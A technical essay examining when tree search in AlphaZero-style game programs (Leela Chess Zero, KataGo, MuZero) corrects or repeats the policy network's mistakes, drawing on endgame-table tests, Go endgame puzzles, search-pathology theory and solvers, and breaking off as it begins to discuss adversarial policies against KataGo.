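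A designer can flatten the prior by taking square roots and rescaling. In the example, this lowers the favourite's prior from 0.9 to 0.36 and raises the winning move's from 0.0001 to 0.0038. Unlike noise at the root, flattening can apply throughout the tree and during play. But by the time the search reaches the winning move, it has spent a quarter of its simulations on the 28 other moves, and it spends a similar share at every level. It therefore searches less deeply into the favourite, which is usually the right move. Flattening the prior completely would give all moves equal priors, and the search would get no guidance from the policy.

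**Gumbel sampling.** Danihelka and colleagues began by observing that a search can do worse than the policy it is supposed to improve. Suppose three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that spends its two simulations on the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, because it never examines the third.

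Their method chooses the moves to examine at random, as follows:

1. For each move, draw a random number g(a) from a Gumbel distribution and add it to the move's logit, which is the logarithm of its prior up to a constant.
2. Keep the n moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing n different moves from the policy, one after another.
3. Visit each of these moves to find its value q(a).
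4. Play the move with the highest g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

In the example, two draws include the third move 49% of the time. When they do, the method plays that move if σ gives the values enough weight, so it averages up to 0.49 instead of 0.2.

If q(a) is the correct value of each move, the method guarantees an average result at least as good as sampling from the policy. The move with the highest g(a) + logit(a) is a sample from the policy, and it is always among the n moves kept. Adding σ(q(a)) can then change the choice only to a move with an equal or higher value. If q(a) is wrong, the search may switch to a worse move.

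When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the method divides the simulations into rounds and drops the lower-ranked half of the moves after each round. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) gives an example with 200 simulations and 16 moves. The 16 moves get 3 visits each in the first round, the best 8 get 6 more, the best 4 get 12 and the last 2 get 28. An unlikely move therefore gets visits in the first round if it is sampled. With Danihelka and colleagues' settings for σ, a value advantage of about 0.17 after that round makes up for a prior 9,000 times lower, if the two moves' random numbers are equal.

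On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with two. With 400 simulations in chess and full-board Go, the Gumbel version performed about as well as MuZero or better. When training the policy, it also gives an unvisited move an estimate of the policy's average value instead of a visit share of zero, so the training target does not penalize the move just because the search skipped it.

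The method has two weaknesses as a check on a confident policy. The first is that the sample usually leaves out moves with very low priors. In the example position, a move with a prior of 0.001 would enter the sample in about 19% of searches, and one with 0.0001 in about 2%. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) notes that this kind of sampling considers moves exactly according to what the agent already knows, and adds root noise to get beyond that knowledge. The second weakness arises when a program turns the randomness off, as Danihelka and colleagues did when they tested their Go players. The sample then contains only the policy's top moves. If it holds 16, the search never tries the seventeenth-ranked move at the root, however many simulations it runs, whereas AlphaZero's rule would eventually try it.

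### Improvement when the values are uncertain

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Gumbel guarantee as unusual, contrasting it with other variants of tree search, which people often use mainly as heuristics. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies the method to tasks with infinitely many possible actions, such as controlling movement. The search cannot visit every action, so it can compare only the candidates it samples. In that paper, the guarantee depends on reliable value estimates and correct backups.

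Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, ask how much a policy should change when the values are only estimates. Their method multiplies a move's estimated advantage over the policy's average by

τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² is the variance expected among the true advantages. If the two are equal, the advantage counts for half. The method improved overall performance in tests that included a Gumbel version of AlphaZero in chess and 9×9 Go. It adjusts what the program does with its evaluations, so it doesn't make the search try more moves. It may even slow the correction of a neglected move, since a good result from only a few visits is usually uncertain and so counts for less.

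The formula treats errors in the value estimates as random, averaging zero and unrelated across moves and positions. Oren and colleagues found this a reasonable description of the errors in their search experiments. The formula does not cover a value network that consistently underrates a whole class of positions.

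## When the value network shares the policy's mistake

A search can examine the winning move thousands of times and still reject it if the value network underrates the positions that follow or overrates those after a losing move. Running more simulations eventually overcomes a low prior, but it can make a wrong value more harmful because the search's choice depends more on the values the longer it runs.

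### How values come to outweigh the prior

In the selection rule, the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, but the average Q does not. If a move has received a share y of the N visits to a position, its bonus is about c × P / (y × √N), which is c/√N when the move's share equals its prior. With c = 1.5, the bonus is 0.15 after 100 simulations, 0.053 after 800, and 0.005 after the 80,000 that AlphaZero runs in a second. By then, a difference of a few hundredths between two averages affects the selection more than a large difference between two priors.

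Suppose the policy gives the right move B a prior of 0.9 and a mistake A a prior of 0.1, but the network's evaluations put A ahead by 0.1. The formula that Grill and colleagues derived for visit shares then gives A the following:

| Simulations | Share of visits for the mistake A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 21% |
| 800 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

The program plays the right move after 100 simulations and the wrong one after 800. Search has overruled a correct policy in this way in real chess endgames. If the policy had shared the value network's preference for the wrong move, the search would have chosen that move at every budget.

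### What averaging removes

Silver and colleagues expected the value output's errors to cancel in a large subtree. How much they cancel depends on how similar the errors are at different leaves, the positions where simulations end.

Suppose the errors of n leaves average zero, each with variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

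Var(mean) = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding leaves shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first, s²r, untouched. For s = 0.2, the standard deviation of the mean is:

| Leaves | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.111 |
| 800 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.110 |

With r = 0.3, averaging over 800 leaves is about as accurate as averaging over three or four independent ones, and nearly all the benefit comes from the first ten leaves.

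These values of r are invented, but the true correlation is almost certainly positive, because all the leaves under one move descend from the same position, often only a few moves back, and the same network evaluates them. If the network mistakes a doomed group of stones in Go for a safe one, it will probably repeat the mistake in most positions where the group is still on the board. Cyclic groups, which form a closed ring, cause errors of this kind.

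Some planning methods assume that these errors are uncorrelated. In their AlphaZero experiments, Oren and colleagues treat the error variance of a move's value as inversely proportional to its number of visits, as in the r = 0 column. If r were 0.3, s²/n would understate the variance after 800 visits by a factor of 240. They do note, when explaining another part of the method, that averaging reduces variance when the errors contain independent or weakly correlated components.

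At least one program, KataGo, tries to correct errors that persist within a subtree, using a method called subtree value bias correction. KataGo is an open-source Go program that extends AlphaZero's design. According to the version 1.8.0 release notes, the correction adds 20 to 50 Elo points in searches of several thousand simulations. A gain that small could mean that such errors seldom decide games, or that the correction catches only some of them.

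A shared error does no harm to the choice of move if all the moves share it equally. If the network overrates every position in the tree by 0.2, the moves keep their order. Let r be the correlation between leaves under the same move and q the correlation between leaves under different moves. With many leaves under each of two moves, the variance of the difference between their averages is about

2s² × (r − q).

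For s = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.155 if q is zero and 0.063 if q is 0.25. The damage comes from errors confined to one move's subtree, such as misjudging a sacrifice that only one of the moves involves.

Even an error that is the same for every position the network evaluates can still change which move the search plays, if the search reaches the end of the game on some lines and not on others. Suppose the network overrates every unfinished position by 0.2. One move forces a draw, which scores exactly 0 under the rules, and another leads to positions worth −0.1, which the network rates at +0.1. The search plays the second move, although the draw is better.

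The formula also treats all leaves alike, whereas a tree search sends more simulations down the lines that look best for the player to move, so positions the network overrates for that player get extra visits. As the search grows, a move's average value approaches its minimax value, which is the value it would have if each player always chose the move that looked best for them. A few evaluations at the ends of the main lines can then determine the result.

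### When deeper search gives worse decisions

Older game programs used minimax directly. They looked a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluated the positions there and passed the values back up the tree. Chess programs played better the deeper they looked, and almost everyone assumed this was true in general. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that deeper search makes decisions more and more random on infinitely many game trees. Over the next few years, Judea Pearl and others analysed this effect, now called search pathology or lookahead pathology.

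In the simplest of Nau's trees, every position has two moves and is a forced win for one of the players. A player who is winning has one move that keeps the win and one that gives it away, and a player who is losing has two losing moves. The evaluation function makes errors with the same probability everywhere, independently from one position to the next. If it only distinguishes wins from losses and is wrong 10% of the time, a player in a winning position finds the right move this often:

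| Search depth in moves | Right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

Choosing at random would achieve 50%. The errors start in positions where every reply loses for the opponent. One wrong evaluation is enough to make a reply look like an escape, and minimax scores the position as if the opponent will take it. Deeper searches produce so many false escapes and false wins that both of the first player's moves usually receive the same value, and the program has to pick one at random. Nau proved that this happens with almost every evaluation function and with all but finitely many combinations of good and bad moves per position, provided the search stops before the end of the game.

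Nau also observed that chess and checkers do not seem to behave like this, and suspected that other factors override the tendency. One factor is that neighbouring positions in real games resemble each other. A chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two moves later. In the board-splitting games that researchers analysed in the 1980s, by contrast, the results of the final positions were independent, so knowing that one position was won did not help predict the result of the one beside it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Nau found in simulations published in 1982 that strong dependence between sibling positions could make the pathology disappear.

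According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and others later reconciled the competing explanations and found that the pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation function that can return only a few values. The pathology is not widespread in real games, but it occurs in some subgames of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

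This similarity between neighbours also has a drawback for a planner. A network will probably give two nearly identical positions nearly identical evaluations, including when both are wrong. Averaging removes these shared errors less effectively than it removes independent errors, the kind that ruin minimax in Nau's trees.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether the kind of search that AlphaZero uses can also become pathological. They studied UCT, an older version without a policy network, in artificial games where they could set the critical rate. This is the probability that an alternative to the right move throws away a win. To see whether high rates are realistic, they sampled chess positions and used deep Stockfish searches in place of ground truth. In 40–50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the right move changed the result.

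With a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, their game is the same as Nau's simplest tree, and it shows how averaging can fail even if every evaluation is correct. The table gives the share of positions that are won for the first player, counting every line of play equally:

| Moves played | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
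| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The two shares approach each other, so an even average over deeper positions becomes less informative about the first move. To avoid this, a search has to concentrate its visits on the best replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT becomes pathological in games with a critical rate of 1 when its exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even with perfect evaluations. For a search of 100 simulations, the constant would have to be about 330, far larger than any sensible setting, so the theorem has little bearing on working programs. Their experiments are more relevant because pathology appeared under a wide range of conditions, although only in artificial games.

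### Whether two outputs of one network err together

A value output can correct the policy only in positions where the value is right and the policy is wrong. In AlphaZero, both outputs use the same layers of the network, which is a reason to expect them to fail together.

The AlphaGo Zero comparison of joint and separate networks does not settle this, because it measured accuracy and playing strength, not how often both outputs are wrong on the same position. Sharing layers could raise the lift and still lower the miss rate if it made the value output accurate enough.

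*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a discussion of Leela Zero, gives some evidence about what the policy and value outputs share. It describes another Go network, trained only to predict human players' next moves, that developed an internal feature a Go player would recognize as predicted territory. The discussion offers this as a reason AlphaGo Zero gained so much from a joint network, because learning to choose moves already produces much of what a network needs to judge positions. If the shared layers assign an area to the wrong player, both outputs start from the same mistake. But the example also suggests that separating the networks would help less than one might hope, since a separate policy network would probably learn its own version of territory from the same games, with some of the same gaps.

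*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's policy and value outputs contradict each other in many positions. The experiments used tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four, all solved games, so the true value of each position is known. Grupen (2023) gives a fuller account of the work in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*.

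In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played perfectly with search, but it played much worse when Grupen had the policy play without it. Grupen also checked the value output on every legal position and found many errors, including won positions that it rated as almost certainly lost, and the reverse. The errors were largest in positions seen rarely or never in training. In some positions, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Grupen attributes these contradictions to the training objective, which has separate terms for the policy and the value but none that makes them consistent.

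Grupen measures the contradictions by converting the values of the positions after each legal move into probabilities, weighting each move by exp(v), and calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and these probabilities. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, so the comparisons with the solved games are stronger evidence. For example, if one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, and the value output correctly rates them +1 and −1, the winning move gets a probability of only 48%. A policy that gives it 99% then has a divergence of about 0.68, even though both outputs favor the winning move.

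A value network is more useful as a check on the policy when the two sometimes disagree. Search could correct Leela's policy on the mate puzzles because the value output usually preferred the right move when the policy did not. If the policy always chose the move with the highest value one step ahead, a one-step search would always agree with it, and that agreement would not be evidence that the move was right. Training already pushes the two toward agreement, because the policy learns to imitate a search guided by the values. Disagreement can also do harm, since a wrong value can overrule a correct policy.

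Grupen's remedy makes the outputs more consistent in two ways. During training, the program sometimes chooses its moves by looking one step ahead with the value output instead of using the search. For each position, it also adds to the training data the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose evaluation differs most from the original's. These changes reduced the measured contradiction by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%. Without the gain in accuracy, the greater consistency would have weakened the check.

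None of this work counts how often the policy and value outputs both fail on the same position. Counting this in a solved game would take only a table like the one above for the policy and planner, with the planner replaced by a one-step choice based on the values. The existing evidence shows that the two outputs' errors do not completely coincide, but not how far they are from independent.

### KataGo against an exact solver

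Go endgames offer a test of full searches. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate battles. An exact solver can analyse each battle and combine the results to find every winning move. The hardest puzzles were 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, along with modified versions of them. White is to move in all of these and wins by half a point with perfect play. Two larger sets contain easier positions, many with four to ten winning moves.

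Husna and Müller tested a weak and a strong KataGo network, first without search and then with 100 visits. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Positions | Weak policy | Weak, 100 visits | Strong policy | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
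| 371 simplified versions of one problem | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the 44 hard problems, the strong policy got an average of 17.6 wrong and the search 11.0. Husna and Müller do not report how many problems both got wrong. If the search never replaced a right move with a wrong one, it missed 63% of the policy's errors. With a similar budget of 128 nodes, Leela's search missed only 8% of the policy's errors on the mate puzzles. A mate is decisive, and the search soon reaches positions it can score from the rules, whereas a half-point win in Go depends on small differences between moves that all look reasonable.

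Search also helped the weak network much less than the strong network on these problems. A search that relies on poor value estimates is less able to correct the policy's mistakes.

Husna and Müller then doubled the budget ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. This looks like search pathology, but with only 22 problems, each counts for 4.5 percentage points, so a few changed answers can produce such a decline. Husna and Müller also suggest that KataGo found a correct move partly by chance in several endgames.

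In the original problem C.3, only the move K1 wins. KataGo's policy favoured another move, J13, but J13 lost ground as the search progressed. The estimated value of K1 rose and then fell, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to F11, a losing move that had started with a low prior. The search had therefore overcome the prior and examined the winning move, but still rejected it. It put White's chance of winning below 40% after every move, including K1. An observer would have noticed that the policy and the search chose different moves, but following the search would have replaced one losing move with another.

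In the modified problem C.11, four moves win. Starting at about 1,600 visits, KataGo chose one of them, P9, but in deeper searches the value of P9 fell and the program switched to C5, which loses. Throughout, it gave losing moves high winning chances and could not distinguish them from winning ones. In Nau's explanation of pathology, too, moves end up with the same value and the choice between them becomes arbitrary. Here, though, this probably happened because the network misjudged the small battles in the same way throughout the search tree. Husna and Müller report that the network had not learned the correct relative values of moves in long corridors and often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less.

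The search also did little to help KataGo find the locally best move, the one that gains most in its part of the board. In the simplified positions where the solver could identify such a move, the strong policy chose it 72.8% of the time and the search 73.8%. Every move that either of them chose still preserved the best result. Values that mainly reflect whether a game is won barely help the search choose between winning moves.

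KataGo's developers have experimented with carrying corrections from one search to another. An optional cache in version 1.16.4 lets a user play through a variation until the program recognizes a good move it had missed, then step back to an earlier position, where the next search is far more likely to find the move. The user still has to guide the program to the position where it first recognizes the move.

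Large errors may be rare in ordinary opening play. The developers of KataGo's opening books report that the main results changed very little as the books grew up to fifty times larger, and that the blind spots they found affected only side variations or lines with a working alternative. This is good evidence against errors that more search would have exposed, but weaker evidence against errors in the network's values, because a network that misevaluated the same positions throughout the book would also produce stable results.

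## What search knows that the network does not, measured in chess endgames

A search gets exact next positions and the results of finished games from the rules of the game, not from the network. It also looks at later positions, which are often easier to judge than the root position. The network evaluates those positions, so what the search learns from them is only partly independent of it.

Chess endgames show how much the extra information is worth, because computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program builds an endgame table by working backwards from finished games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, so the values are exact.

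### Leela against perfect play

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these tables to test Leela Chess Zero in three- and four-piece endgames. Haque's 2021 master's thesis of the same title gives more detailed counts and adds a five-piece endgame. The tests covered all positions, up to symmetry, in which the player to move could win or draw but could also spoil that result. A move counted as an error if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win still counted as correct.

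The strong network in these tests was the best of its training run up to May 2021, with an Elo rating of 3,062 from games against other versions of itself. With three pieces on the board, its policy made five errors in about 54,000 positions, and a search of 400 simulations made none. With four pieces, it made the following numbers of errors:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
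|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haque also tested a weak network, saved after only 60 updates from random play. In the pawn endgame, its policy made 474,896 errors without search and still made 19,066 with 1,600 simulations. Doubling the budget cut the strong network's errors by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3, but the weak network's by only about 1.5. Both searches used the same rules, so exact rules alone do not make a search accurate. With 400 simulations, the weak network still made twice as many errors as the strong network made without search.

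The policy and the search also tended to fail on different kinds of positions. Haque sorted the positions by decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of half-moves to mate with best play. For a drawn one, it is the largest number of half-moves to mate after a losing move. The policy erred most often at depths that few positions had, even when mate was close, perhaps because it had seen too few examples. In queen against rook, the 400-simulation search erred only at high depths, and the number of positions at a depth made no difference. In two other endgames, a few search errors remained at low depths. A long win is not necessarily hard to find. In the longest win with queen and rook against queen, which takes 131 half-moves, both the policy and the search chose a winning move from the start.

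### How many errors were shared

Haque did not count the positions where the policy and the search were both wrong, but the thesis contains enough information to set an upper limit. It lists 17 positions with a pawn on each side where the policy was right and all three searches were wrong. The longest search, at 1,600 simulations, made 52 errors, so the policy shared at most 35 of them. The number may be lower, because the list leaves out positions where the policy and one of the shorter searches were right but the longest search was wrong.

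If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be

20,884 × 52 / 4,733,080 ≈ 0.23,

so the lift is at most 35 / 0.23, or about 150. The same calculation works for pawn against rook and for the five-piece endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. For the latter Haque tested a 1% sample and gave error rates, so the counts below are approximate.

| | Pawn against pawn | Pawn against rook | Queen and rook against queen |
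|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4,733,080 | 5,514,997 | 830,716 |
| Policy errors | 20,884 | 13,227 | 15,430 |
| Search errors, 1,600 simulations | 52 | 26 | 231 |
| Listed positions with policy right, all searches wrong | 17 | 2 | 27 |
| Shared errors, at most | 35 | 24 | 204 |
| Shared errors if independent | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4.3 |
| Lift, at most | 150 | 385 | 48 |
| Policy errors corrected, at least | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

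The search corrected nearly all of the policy's errors in every column. But in the pawn endgame, up to two thirds of the search's own errors were on positions where the policy was also wrong, although the policy was wrong on only 0.4% of all positions. The five-piece endgame has the lowest lift, even though the search left the largest share of the policy's errors uncorrected there. The policy was wrong on 1.9% of positions in that endgame, so the lift could not have exceeded 54, compared with a maximum of 227 in the pawn endgame.

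The thesis also suggests a lower limit, because Haque remarks that in most cases where a deeper search failed, the policy and the shorter searches had failed too. If this was true of the 89 errors that remained at 1,600 simulations across the six four-piece endgames, the policy also made at least 45 of them. At most 35 of those can come from the other five endgames, so at least ten come from the pawn endgame, which gives a lift of at least 44.

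Difficulty explains part of this lift. Suppose all the policy's and the search's errors in the pawn endgame fell within a group of 31,000 hard positions, and the two sets of errors were independent of each other within that group. The policy would be wrong on two thirds of the group, so about 35 of the search's 52 errors would coincide with the policy's, and the overall lift would be 150 even though neither system influenced the other. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the counts are consistent with it. Separating difficulty from dependence would require several networks trained from scratch, as described earlier.

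### Four positions

Haque and colleagues traced individual searches to find out why they succeeded or failed. In one position where each player has a queen, Black can force mate in three moves with a check on g1, while a check on a1 only draws. The policy gave the drawing check a prior of 10.7% and the winning one 9.7%. The value output was 0.35 after the winning check and 0.01 after the drawing check. A forced mate should be worth 1, so 0.35 was far too low, but the winning check still had the higher value, and the search switched to it after a few simulations.

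In one of the 17 pawn positions, White wins by advancing a pawn two squares, while a king move only draws. The policy slightly preferred the pawn move, but the value output rated the resulting position at only 0.11, against 0.15 after the king move, and the search chose the king move at all three budgets. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's new queen with a series of checks. The network rated the positions at the end of this line, seven moves later, above 0.99. When the search began to reach them, at about 2,200 simulations, the pawn move's average value rose sharply, and from 2,700 simulations Leela played it.

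In an endgame with a white pawn against a rook, the policy and the values were wrong in the same way. The policy gave a drawing king move a prior of 32% and a winning one 28%, and their values were 0.91 and 0.85. The search also chose the drawing move and switched to a winning one only after about 12,000 simulations, so it agreed with the policy on the wrong move at all three test budgets.

In the five-piece endgame, the search favored drawing moves over the policy's correct move for much longer. White has a king, queen and rook against a king and queen, and is in check. Blocking with the rook wins, as does one of the king moves, but the other three king moves draw. The policy chose the rook move, and at first the search did too. After 36 simulations, a drawing king move had the higher average value, and it kept the lead at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Another drawing move then received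 the most visits until 80,187 simulations, when the search settled on the winning king move. AlphaZero would have needed about a second to search that far. Haque describes this as a local case of search pathology, since a search of 36 simulations was right and one of 80,000 was wrong. The disagreement between the policy and the search would have signalled a problem here, but following the search would have turned a win into a draw.

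### Newer networks

The strong network dates from 2021, and Leela's networks have improved since. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the raw policy of BT4, a newer transformer network, is 270 Elo points stronger than that of the project's best network of the older, convolutional type. Policies like this probably make fewer endgame errors, but the rating gain does not show how many of the remaining errors their searches also make.

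Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, repeated part of the experiment with newer versions of both engines. They compared the engines' choices without search in endgames of three to five pieces. To make the comparison fair, they ran both at a rating of 2,850, the highest available for Stockfish. This setting probably explains why their Leela did worse than Haque's. In rook against rook, theirs made 9,150 errors in 2.7 million positions, while Haque's made 252 in 2.4 million. In four endgames where the engines differed most, a search of up to 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' errors. The results confirm that a short search helps, but they do not update the overlap calculation.

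There is some evidence that Stockfish and Leela fail on different positions. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish got wrong, but only 51% of those Leela got wrong. An engine with different weaknesses could catch errors that Leela's search misses, though Sadmine and colleagues did not report how many positions both engines got wrong.

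### Finished games can teach the wrong lesson

Chess endgames are a favourable test for search because pieces leave the board and the rules soon settle the result. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, contrasts this with Go, which does not get simpler towards the end. This difference may be one reason search helped KataGo less in the Go endgames described in the previous section.

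Exact results at the end of a game do not guarantee good play at the beginning. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

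On square boards, where the first player can win by copying the opponent after the right opening move, the program played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. On a 9×10 board it found a best move in 61% of the positions that had one, and on a 10×11 board in 47%. Its first move was wrong in all 120 games on these boards. In the games they traced move by move, it played consistently well only near the end, when little of the board remained. In Connect Four it matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and its first error usually came on the first or second move.

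A finished game gives the correct score for its last position, but it can give the wrong score for earlier ones. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 117 of 814 theoretically lost positions because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. In Chomp, the player to move won from 3% of lost positions on the smaller board and 4% on the larger. When such a game enters the training data, the value network learns to score the lost position as a win, and a later search that stops at a similar position gets the wrong evaluation.

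Adding the solver's best moves to the policy's training improved play without any change to the search. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program then made no errors in 60 games, though it still found a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly sampled positions. In Connect Four its match rate rose to 84.9%, but it never played a perfect game. Kong and colleagues suggest that the information from search was too weak to teach perfect play. The training runs used only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, so they do not show how well a program trained on millions of games would play.

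Training programs often stop long games and may record an estimate as the result. In one run of Braun's chess program, that estimate came from a shallow search of the preceding position. To save computation, the program also kept late positions out of most of its training and searched them less. The network was therefore trained little on endgames and often failed to win from a clear advantage before the move limit, so more games ended with an estimate. Braun fixed this by running a full search wherever a game stopped and using those positions in training. The new scores were better founded, but they still depended on the network.

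### When the rules are learned too

MuZero replaces the rules inside the search with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the model can learn whatever internal rules make planning most accurate. MuZero's simulations therefore don't compute the exact next position or return an exact result.

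In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well such models evaluate actions that the agent rarely takes. They trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For each sampled situation, they compared the rewards the model predicted for every short sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence would earn. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Overruling the policy means choosing an action to which the policy gives a lower probability, so a check relies on the model where its error tends to be larger.

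They then ran searches with equal priors, so that the policy no longer guided the search. To test the model by itself, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search with the real rules. Restoring the policy's priors helped, partly because they kept the search on actions whose outcomes the model predicted well.

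Flattening the priors slows the search in both AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero's rules remain just as accurate, but MuZero's search also enters situations where its model is less reliable, so removing the policy's influence on what the search examines may weaken the evaluations. With the priors in place, planning still improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

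The learned rules can be much better in board games. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to turn MuZero's internal states back into boards. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the reconstructed boards stayed accurate for a few moves and blurred after about 20. Errors were generally larger in positions from early training, which the final network no longer encountered. They found that planning made up for many of the model's inaccuracies, although very large search trees could make play worse.

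### Solvers and proof checkers

A check can use a network to guide its search without using it to determine what to accept. Exact endgame tables already do part of this, because a search that reaches a position in the table can look up the true value instead of estimating it. *Learning to Play* attributes much of the strength of Chinook, a world champion checkers program, to its table of all positions with up to eight pieces.

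Solvers go further and accept an answer only when they have proved it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that determine whether a group of stones can escape capture. A network trained much like AlphaZero suggests moves and estimates values, which determine what the search examines next. But the solver counts a line as won only when the stones are unconditionally alive, meaning the opponent could not capture them even by playing any number of moves in a row. To prove that a group lives, the solver needs one move that works at each of the defender's turns, against every relevant attack. It can skip attacks outside the area that the defence depends on, since they cannot change the result.

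The network gave wrong values in two problems with rare patterns. In one, Black lives by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. After one move in the solution, the network rated White's position at 0.99, where 1 is a certain win. In the other, White lives by sacrificing three stones, and the network rated Black's position at 0.99 after the correct first move. The faster of the two solvers proved the right result in both, after about 47,000 and 23,000 positions respectively. An ordinary planner that stopped early could have rejected the correct moves because of these values.

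However, a solver may take a long time or not finish. The faster solver proved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each. In another problem, the network gave an inferior move a prior of 0.24 and a better one 0.13, so the slower solver spent about 300,000 simulations on the inferior move before solving the problem with the other. Assuming the solver has no programming errors, a mistaken network can delay or prevent a proof, but it cannot cause a false acceptance, in which a check passes a wrong answer.

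The proof covers only the goal the designers specified. In two of the seven problems Shih and colleagues examined closely, a solver found a different answer from the book's. One was a valid alternative that the book did not mention. The other saved the group but kept less territory, and the book had marked it as a failure. The solver's goal was only to keep the stones alive, so the amount of territory did not count.

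Proof checkers similarly separate proposing an answer from judging it. A language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker then tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the checker replaces the reward model in best-of-N, drawing more answers can only help, because wrong proofs do not pass. However, the checker does not test whether the formal statement matches what the person meant to ask. If the same language model mistranslates the question into the formal language, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

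## Mistakes that millions of simulations did not correct in Go

Search corrected nearly all of the policy's errors in chess endgames, but it corrects very few of the errors the Go program KataGo makes in judging large groups of stones that close in a ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to steer games into such positions. That program won most of its games even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

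### Groups, liberties and rings

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, which removes all its stones from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so capturing one very large group usually decides the game.

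A group sometimes grows into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can still capture it as usual, by surrounding it from outside and filling its liberties, unless its owner first captures the stones inside or breaks out. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who has played for only a few months might find the move that saves the group.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

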